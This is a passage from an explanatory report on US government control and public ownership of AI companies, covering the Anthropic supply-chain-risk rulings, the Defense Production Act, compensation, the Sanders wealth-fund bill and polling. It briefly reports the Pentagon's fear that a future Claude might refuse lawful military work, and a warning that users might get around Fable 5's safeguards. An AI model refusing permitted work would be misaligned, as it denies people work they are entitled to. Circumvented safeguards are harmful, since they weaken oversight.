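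Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that officials had punished the company for public criticism, which the Constitution protects, and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that they had gone far beyond Section 3252, which does not allow the Pentagon to make its contractors cut all ties with a supplier. Nor had they acted as if they feared sabotage, since the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The measures could still have cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026, according to an unchallenged company estimate that the U.S. District Court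 for the Northern District of California accepted.

In its own case, by contrast, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court considered financial harm to one company less serious than judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse work the military considered lawful. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 Act.

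Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the Act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with installed models. According to law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. On that reasoning, almost any developer could be a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

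Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed three major panel rulings in the executive's favour since 2018, and Morse expects it to take this case too (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it for their other customers.

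The Pentagon was able to cut Anthropic off because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. If Anthropic had been the only company able to supply what the military wanted, blacklisting it would have hurt the military too, and Hegseth would have had more reason to carry out his threat to compel it.

### Licences, security rules and the White House Accord

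No federal law requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model. The executive can restrict exports of AI technology under existing law, but requiring a general licence, like the one for nuclear reactors, would need a new statute.

Officials have still found ways to influence releases. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day period for the government to examine a new model before release. Some AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects this access, even though the order calls it voluntary. Developers depend on officials for contracts, permits and electricity, so they may find such a request hard to refuse.

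The restriction on Fable 5 was less orderly. Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly warned officials that users might be able to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review's account suggests that the White House, intelligence agencies, Amazon and Anthropic improvised the response, without settled rules on who had the final say.

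On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's report on the signing describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

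On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton can coordinate agencies and press companies to keep their promises. But a president cannot give an appointee powers he does not have himself, so Congress would have to grant any authority to take shares, board seats or model weights.

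### Has control grown lever by lever?

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the US government would take control of AI gradually and nationalise companies only as a last resort. They listed thirteen groups of measures it could use. Some are mild, such as reporting rules and inspections. Others would give officials seats on a developer's board, a say over its customers and computing power, or ownership of its research. They expected officials to use more of these measures as national security concerns grew, and to stop once they had the control they wanted.

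Cheng and Katzke thought a full takeover unlikely because officials believe private competition keeps America ahead, owners would fight it in court, and frontier research at companies such as Google is hard to separate from the rest of the business. But these obstacles may matter only while officials regard AI as a fairly normal industry. A government convinced that a rival was about to build AI far more capable than any human would probably go ahead despite the cost and the lawsuits.

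Events since 2024 support the prediction that government control would stop short of ownership, but they do not show that control increasing steadily. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computer clusters. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and 17 months later his administration was asking for early access to models. Most of the powers on the list limit what developers may do, but in its dispute the Pentagon used its contracts to try to remove limits that a developer had set.

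A draft bill by US Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of everyone else's, and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. The government pays for what it orders, and the company is not liable to customers whose orders it delays as a result. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

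A president could most easily use the Act to demand more of what a developer already sells, for example by requiring it to serve the military first when computing power is short. Hegseth's demand would have been harder to enforce. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms, and that an unrestricted Claude was not a product it sold. The government could have replied that the Act is broader than those rules, which it is free to change. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on this.

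Even a successful order would have given the Pentagon only a service. The Act does not let a president choose a company's directors, take its shares or decide what it trains next. The 1950 version let the president requisition property for defence, but Congress allowed this power to expire in 1953.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on seizure dates from the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared that American troops would run short of weapons. Truman did not rely on any specific statute. Congress had created other procedures for such disputes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants.

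The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. The government returned the mills and the workers went on strike.

Judges now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential actions into three categories:

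1. A president who acts with the authorisation of Congress has the most power, because he can use its authority as well as his own.
2. A president who acts when Congress has been silent is in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
3. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. He can win only if the Constitution gives him an authority that Congress cannot limit.

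Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had chosen other ways to deal with strikes.

Suppose a president ordered a developer to hand over its model weights to a military data centre. If Congress had passed a law allowing the government to take custody of dangerous models and pay for them, the order would fall in Jackson's first category, and judges would almost certainly uphold it. Without such a law, the president's lawyers might turn to the Selective Service Act of 1948, which allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders. But Congress wrote that act for factories and mines, and no court has decided whether it covers model weights.

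The lawyers would next argue that Congress has never considered model weights, which would put the order in the zone of twilight, where a real emergency counts in the president's favour. The developer would reply that Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property and deliberately let it lapse, so the order should be treated like the steel seizure. The developer's argument looks stronger if the government wants to keep the weights permanently. A president who only wanted to stop a dangerous release for a few days would have a better chance of winning.

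A court victory might come too late to help the developer. The steel companies won 55 days after Truman's order and got their mills back, but officials could return a model's weights and secretly keep a copy. The developer would need a judge to intervene within hours. In 2026, Anthropic waited 27 days for Judge Lin to suspend the Pentagon's measures.

Anthropic also relied on *Youngstown* for the claim it lost in its own case. It argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that the company's short references to procurement laws and Congress's control of spending did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his powers. Truman had taken over private property, whereas Trump had told his own agencies what not to buy. *Youngstown* therefore protects a developer much better against the seizure of its model weights than against the loss of its government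 contracts.

### What would compensation cost?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Judges interpret public use broadly. If Congress has authorised a taking and the owners can sue for payment, judges will usually let it go ahead and settle the price later. The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets count as property, so the government would probably owe money even if it took only a model's weights. Setting a price would be difficult because nobody sells the weights of a leading model.

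Shares are easier to value, since compensation normally equals their market price on the day the government takes them. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, but news reports valued the company differently. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives about $1.3 trillion, while Marketplace gives roughly $1.75 trillion. Both figures are correct because they count different shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* explains that the lower figure counts only shares that already existed. The higher one, which it rounds to $1.8 trillion, is "fully diluted", meaning that it also counts shares the company has promised to employees and others.

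The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in taxes and other receipts in the 2025 fiscal year. At Anthropic's first closing price, compensation would compare with that sum as follows:

| | All of Anthropic | Half of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares only | $1.3 trillion: 25% of a year's receipts, or three months | $650 billion: 12.5%, or six weeks |
| Fully diluted | $1.75 trillion: 34%, or four months | $875 billion: 17%, or two months |

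The actual cost would probably fall between the rows, because an employee with an option to buy a share at $20 would lose only the difference between $20 and the market price. Congress could borrow the money, but at 4.5% interest, $1.75 trillion would cost about $79 billion a year, which the company's future profits might or might not cover. The government would also take on the company's computing commitments.

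The date of the taking could affect compensation as much as the method used to calculate the company's value. Anthropic's fully diluted value fell from about $2.01 trillion to $1.75 trillion between its first trade and its first close. Weeks earlier, some investors had thought the company might be worth $1.1 trillion. Talk of nationalisation would also move the price, although judges generally try to exclude changes in value caused by the taking.

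Owning half of the shares would still not give the government control. Congress would also have to either take the founders' Class F share or change the voting rights by law. The Class F share has no market price, so a judge would have to decide its value. If Congress changed the voting rights instead, the founders would probably sue.

### Is a tax paid in shares a tax or a taking?

Congress would owe the owners no compensation if it could collect their shares as a tax. That would save the government between $650 billion and $875 billion on the half of Anthropic that Senator Sanders wants it to take.

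The simplest method would be to make a company issue new shares to a public fund, as in Meidner's plan for Sweden, but in a single step that doubles the total number of shares. At Anthropic's first closing price, this would reduce the value of each share from $97.17 to about $48.59.

The argument that this is a tax starts from Congress's broad constitutional power to raise revenue. The Supreme Court has long declined to strike down taxes merely because they are very high, and in 2013 it repeated that taxes are not takings. Supporters could add that new shares belong to no one until the company issues them, so the government would not be seizing anything an owner already had.

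Opponents of a levy of half the shares in a few companies would cite a 2015 Supreme Court case about raisins. To keep prices up, the government used to order growers to hand over part of their crop, and one year it demanded 47%. The Court ruled that this was a taking. The levy looks similar, because the government would be demanding a particular asset from particular owners. The Court has also said that the government should not make a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear.

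A second problem would remain even if judges accepted that the levy was a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. A tax on owning shares would probably be direct. Each state would then owe an amount based on its population, even if hardly anyone there owned Anthropic shares, and no workable levy could meet that rule. Congress might instead describe the levy as a charge for doing business as a corporation, which the Court allowed in 1911. But that charge was 1% of a year's profits, whereas this levy would take half of a company's entire value. In a 2024 tax case, four of the nine justices also indicated that a rise in an asset's value is not income until the owner sells the asset or otherwise receives the gain.

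A one-time transfer of half the shares in a handful of companies would therefore probably count as a taking, or fail as an unapportioned direct tax. A yearly tax on profits that companies could pay in cash or new shares would be much safer legally, since it would be an income tax with an unusual means of payment. Meidner's original plan was similar, but it did not let companies pay in cash.

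## Do voters want public ownership of AI, and what has been proposed?

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 38-page U.S. Senate bill that would make AI companies pay a tax in shares. He calls the levy an excise tax on AI activity, presumably because a charge on doing business is more likely to survive a court challenge than a tax on owning shares. Earlier that month, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had argued that AI models owe their value to the writing, art and conversation of millions of people, so the public should receive part of the wealth and have a direct say in how the technology develops.

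### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes frontier developers such as OpenAI, chipmakers such as Nvidia, and companies that run large AI data centres or build AI-driven robots. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives an estimate that implies the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion in total. Anthropic accounts for about a tenth of that, so the fund would consist mostly of other businesses.

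A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days. Afterwards the AI company could not share a director with its former parent, be owned by a company outside AI, or enter a joint venture with one. Google would have to part with DeepMind. Read literally, the rule would also stop Amazon and Google from keeping their shares in Anthropic. The deadline is very tight, given that AT&T took about two years to break up in the early 1980s. A company could not escape the rule by moving abroad if it kept its managers and much of its business in the United States.

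### How many new shares half requires

Suppose an AI company has 100 shares. To give the public fund half the company, it must issue 100 new shares to the fund. Issuing 50 would give the fund only a third, because it would own 50 shares out of 150. In general, a company with N shares must issue N × f / (1 − f) new ones to give the fund a fraction f of the total. A 5% stake requires just over five new shares for every 100 existing ones.

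The fund would also keep its half as the company issued new shares. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the tax applies to later share issues, including shares that employees receive as pay. For every ten new shares that go to employees or investors, the fund would get ten more for free.

This would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. If a company worth $200 billion sold $10 billion of new shares, it would also have to give the fund $10 billion worth. The fund would already own half of the company, so it would bear half of the dilution, and the private owners would lose about $5 billion. Borrowing the money would avoid this loss, so the bill gives companies a reason to pay for data centres with debt.

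### What half of the votes would control

The fund would receive half of every class of shares, whatever a company's own rules say about issuing them. Anthropic has one Class F share, which carries the founders' votes, and one Class T share, which the trust uses to elect most directors. It would therefore have to give the fund a second share of each class. If the votes in each class were split equally, the fund could deadlock with the founders or the trust, and the bill provides no way to break a tie.

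In a company with only ordinary shares, owning half of them would usually be enough for control, because some shareholders never vote. If the fund held 100 of 200 shares and the owners of 80 of the others voted, the fund would cast 100 of the 180 votes, or 56%.

Sanders had promised the government "equal representation" on each board, but the bill requires the fund's managers to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At many American companies, whoever wins a majority of the votes can fill every seat, so the fund might elect the whole board at one company and face a deadlock at another.

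The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders hopes the directors would stop decisions that could cause widespread job losses. Those decisions may also be the most profitable, so protecting jobs could leave less money for the public.

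Sanders also wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. A pause at only one company would mostly benefit its rivals, so the obvious way would be for the fund's managers to vote for the same pause at every frontier developer. But the bill forbids them to use their votes to coordinate how rival companies compete, and a developer could argue that a joint pause does that.

### Who would choose the commissioners

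An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, with seven members serving five-year terms, would manage the fund and vote its shares. Axios, Roll Call and Newsday report that the president would nominate or appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says nominees would come from a bipartisan list provided by Congress.

The bill gives the leaders of the majority more power than either description suggests. The president must choose commissioners from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. Senior members of the minority have only a right to be consulted, on five of the seven posts. No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party. If one party held both chambers, its leaders would write all seven lists, including those for the three seats their party could not fill.

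The president would have 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, but the leaders would have no deadline for submitting one. Companies would owe their shares 90 days after the bill became law, so the fund could own half of the industry before anyone had the authority to vote its shares. Voters could at least follow the commission's work once it began, because it would have to publish its votes every quarter. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

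### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sanders's office says the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of the about 342 million people in the United States. Alaska's oil fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

Congress would have to appropriate money for the payment every year. The bill only authorises it to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, and Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending it to individuals. The official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, nonetheless describes a yearly dividend that the fund will distribute.

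The fund would also need cash for its payouts. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, although the bill's wording is only that no payout may require a sale. Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledges that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so paying the fund $350 billion would mean paying private owners another $350 billion. The total of $700 billion a year is more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies paid in dividends in 2024. If AI companies paid out 1.2% of their value a year, about normal for large American companies, the fund would receive $84 billion, or about $246 per person.

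Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no invested money to lose. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the permitted payout would shrink as a result.

### What Trump and the companies have suggested

In early June 2026 President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them. He described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call. He gave no percentage and did not mention votes. Axios called the Sanders bill a "supercharged version" of ideas that members of the administration were already discussing. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump had signed an executive order that year directing the creation of a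 sovereign wealth fund.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that could distribute its returns directly to citizens, but it has been less specific about the stake than about the payout. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), companies would donate the shares, and industry sources expected between 1% and 5%. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested 5%. Even if every business covered by the Sanders bill gave that much, Sanders's formula would pay only about $100 per person a year. A donation would spare taxpayers the cost of buying the shares, but the administration would probably still need Congress's permission to hold shares in private companies.

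Altman proposed a larger transfer in 2021. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) describes his plan for an American Equity Fund, to which companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If they issued new shares and the public kept them all, the public would own half of each company after about 28 years, roughly as fast as under Meidner's plan in Sweden. But Altman wanted to give some of the shares directly to adults. The votes attached to those shares would be spread among more than 250 million people, who would find it hard to act together.

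Sanders cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry supporters of an AI wealth fund. In the statements he quotes, none of them endorses a compulsory 50% transfer, and Musk mentions only federal payments to people who lose work, not a fund. Anthropic comes closest to endorsing public control, because it has suggested that a national fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, which would not require public ownership of shares.

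| Proposal | Public holding | Votes | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50%, compulsory | Half of every share class | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year, if Congress appropriates it | Introduced June 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Trump's partnership | Not specified | Not specified | A share of the gains | Talks announced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's donated shares | 5% reported | At most 5%, too few to control a company | Payments to citizens | Company proposal |
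| Altman's 2021 fund | Shares worth 2.5% of company value each year | Spread among individual adults | Cash and shares | Essay |

Roll Call thought the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders will have to reintroduce it after that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. September's White House Accord does not cover public shareholdings.

### What did 69% of Americans support?

The best-known evidence of public support is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), in which 69% backed transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Verasight released it as its own survey and named no outside sponsor. The 69% comes from only 849 of the 1,690 adults who took part. Verasight told this group that a senator had proposed a bill to require AI companies to hand over half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public", then asked whether they supported or opposed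 the idea.

Verasight gave the other 841 people the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the plan. The published margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, or about four points for each half, so the five-point difference could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the plan when the question didn't name Sanders. Republican support was 48% when it did.

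Nearly six in ten Republicans supported the plan, which is striking for a proposal to take half of an industry's shares. But much of the support was lukewarm. Of the 849, 21% strongly supported the plan and 48% somewhat supported it. The published results also list only four answers, two for and two against. On another question in the same survey, Verasight let people say they didn't know enough, and 56% felt unable to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. Some of the people who somewhat supported the transfer had probably never thought about it before.

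The wording was favourable in other ways. Verasight did not mention who would vote the shares, or that pension savers' existing AI shares would lose about half their value. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) warns that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in detail. It also argues that asking about "forcing" companies invites a different answer, but Verasight used the milder "require". The Swedish employers' campaign of 1981 and 1982 shows how far opinion can move once opponents describe the drawbacks.

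Verasight also surveyed 1,000 adults in early June, asking them to choose as many as they liked from a list of seven AI policies that did not include public ownership. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular choice, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. Free retraining followed at 37.3%, while 17.7% wanted to ban AI and 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. These results do not contradict the 69%, because people usually tick fewer items on a list than they approve when asked about each one. They suggest that a share of the money is one popular demand among several.

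Public stakes in AI may be more popular than public stakes in companies generally. After the Intel deal in August 2025, a PUP Research poll found that 52% of independents favoured government stakes in American companies and 48% opposed them, according to The Washington Times. Ten months later, Verasight found that 77% of independents supported the AI transfer. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, or people may prefer "a fund owned by the American public" to a stake owned by the government.

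### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between packages of policies. Unlike polls that ask about one policy at a time, this method can show what people would give up to get a policy. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

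Each participant saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would regulate, and whether regulation would be national or international. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks. Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could calculate how much each affected people's choices.

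Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, but only by about three points. If these effects simply add up, people would choose a safety-first plan that lets companies regulate themselves over an innovation-first plan with government regulation.

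People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government regulation of AI to company self-regulation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all countries, people favoured government regulation in policing and war, but not clearly in the workplace, where many of the economic effects of AI will occur. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices.

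Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and the market, does not match what people want, including Americans. Their evidence is much stronger on safety than on who should be in charge. Many people would accept company self-regulation if it kept them safe, since even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment covered the regulation of AI but not its ownership.

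### Wanting the money, the rules or the control

American polls also show broad support for regulation. In Verasight's June survey, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety tests, and 89% wanted independent reviews before release. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers. In a May poll of registered voters, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Shortly before the November 2026 elections, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

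Support falls when people are asked whether the government should be in charge. Verasight found that 49% of respondents thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, while 15% preferred the companies and 35% were unsure. In September 2026 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans wanted companies and the government to manage AI together.

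Distrust of technology companies has grown, but many people who want AI regulation also doubt that the government can do it well. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked* (2026) reported in January that 63% of voters had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In June, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52% saw big technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019, while 47% thought the opposite.

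Trust also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet four months later, Democrats were the strongest supporters of the half-share transfer. They probably did not imagine commissioners chosen by President Trump voting the public's shares, as would happen if the bill passed during his term.

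The 69% result is therefore good evidence that Americans want a share of AI's wealth, but weak evidence that they want the state to run AI companies. A better survey would describe to some people a fund with non-voting shares and to others one whose votes political appointees control, and tell both groups what the transfer might cost them. Similar support for both would suggest that most people care mainly about the money. In that case, a president could satisfy much of the demand with donated, non-voting shares and yearly payments, and company heads would keep all the control they have now.

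## Do elected governments do what most voters want?

Public support makes a policy more likely to become law, but most popular proposals still fail. American researchers have argued for more than a decade about whose support counts, and whether politicians follow middle-income voters at all. Their evidence gives a rough idea of the odds that a proposal such as transferring half of AI companies' shares to the public would become law.

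### How researchers measure responsiveness

Researchers usually begin with old opinion polls. They collect questions about specific proposals, note what percentage of people favoured each one, and check whether the government adopted it within a few years. They then estimate a simple equation:

Policy = α + β × support + error

Here β measures responsiveness. If β is zero, a proposal with 80% support is no more likely to pass than one with 20%. The constant α shows whether, overall, the government adopts more or less than the public wants.

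Another measure, called congruence, is how often the majority gets its way. A government can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a legislature passes 10% of the proposals that three in ten people support, and 40% of those that seven in ten support. It responds to opinion, but majorities that want change usually don't get it.

The political scientist Martin Gilens assembled the best-known American data. He and his team collected poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes, and kept 1,779 after dropping proposals that the government had partly adopted. For each one, they estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change happened within four years. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

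### The finding that average citizens have almost no influence

Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They treated people at the 50th percentile as average citizens and those at the 90th as the economic elite. Bashir (2015) reprints their main results, in which a higher number means that policy followed a group's preferences more closely:

| Group | Considered alone | All three considered together |
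|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to influence policy until the regression controls for the preferences of richer people and interest groups. Their estimated influence then falls almost to zero. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens usually got what they wanted only when richer people wanted it too. News reports called the United States an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not.

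The "affluent" in this study were not especially rich. Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had found belonged to millionaires and billionaires, but their data contain no separate figures for people that wealthy.

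The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent people want much the same things. Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page thought that polling errors common to both groups explained part of this, so they adjusted the figure to 0.78. Even at that level, it is hard to estimate each group's separate influence with a regression.

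Bashir tested how badly this could mislead. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and applied a regression similar to Gilens and Page's. In over 20% of trials, it estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero. Gilens and Page's method therefore could not rule out a substantial influence for average citizens. Their conclusion could still be right, because a true value near zero would produce the published result more often.

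### Who wins when the rich and the middle disagree?

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people were on the same side of 1,594 of 1,779 proposals (89.6%). On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group 87 times (47%), a gap small enough to be due to chance.

This seems to refute the claim that average citizens generally lose to the rich. But how often each group wins depends partly on what it wants. When the two disagreed, the middle more often preferred to keep things as they were, and in American politics that is the easier side to be on. Of the middle's 87 victories, 67 consisted of a proposal failing. The picture changes if the proposals are sorted by who wanted them:

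| Majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 978 | about 39% |
| Affluent only | 107 | 37% |
| Middle only | 78 | 26% |
| Neither | 616 | 23% |

Branham and colleagues report the two middle percentages, and Bashir reports the last. The first percentage can be calculated from the total of 588 proposals that the government adopted.

Proposals that only the middle wanted were adopted hardly more often than those neither group wanted, while proposals that only the affluent wanted were adopted almost as often as those both wanted. This pattern fits Gilens and Page's argument better than the near-even split of victories does. But it rests on few cases, and the affluent may have wanted things that were easier to pass. Branham and colleagues also found that the rich did not always pull policy to the right. For example, the affluent supported access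 to the abortion pill RU-486, and it was approved although a majority of the middle opposed it.

Enns, who works at Cornell University and at Verasight, the firm behind the 69% poll result on AI shares, identified a flaw in another of Gilens's methods. To separate rich from poor, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. He found that policy followed the affluent and ignored the poor. Enns argues that this selection created the result:

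1. At any given level of support, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass.
2. Because Gilens selected for a gap, the poor's support for those proposals tended to be low. Their support for the other proposals, which passed less often, tended to be high.
3. Within each set, more support from the poor went with a better chance of passing. Once the sets were combined, the difference between them hid this.

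Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns built artificial data in which rich and poor had equal influence, but Gilens's method found strong influence for the rich and none for the poor. Enns then corrected the method for the paradox and tested it on data in which only one group had influence. The corrected method wrongly found influence for both. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group the government follows.

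Gilens answered an earlier version of this criticism in 2015, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. Enns had argued that middle-income voters don't revolt because policy usually matches their preferences anyway. Gilens replied that the match was not close enough to satisfy them. Both accept that some of the match may be coincidence, which would not protect middle-income voters if their interests later diverged from those of affluent voters.

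Enns's data do support the conclusion that the public as a whole and organised business both influence policy, with neither dominating. The views of the whole public are easier to distinguish from those of interest groups. On the same scale, he estimates an effect of 3.11 for public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business could be due to chance.

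A senator's party also matters. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly because it gave partisanship little attention. A Republican senator deciding on AI shares may care less about the 69% of Americans who support the transfer than about Republicans, whose support fell below half when Verasight named Senator Sanders.

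The table above suggests that even a proposal with majority support in both income groups has roughly a four in ten chance of becoming law within four years. Taking half of an industry is far more drastic than most proposals in the data, so its chances are probably worse. The people with the most to lose are also much richer and better organised than the higher-income group in the data.

### Berlin voted to take over its big landlords

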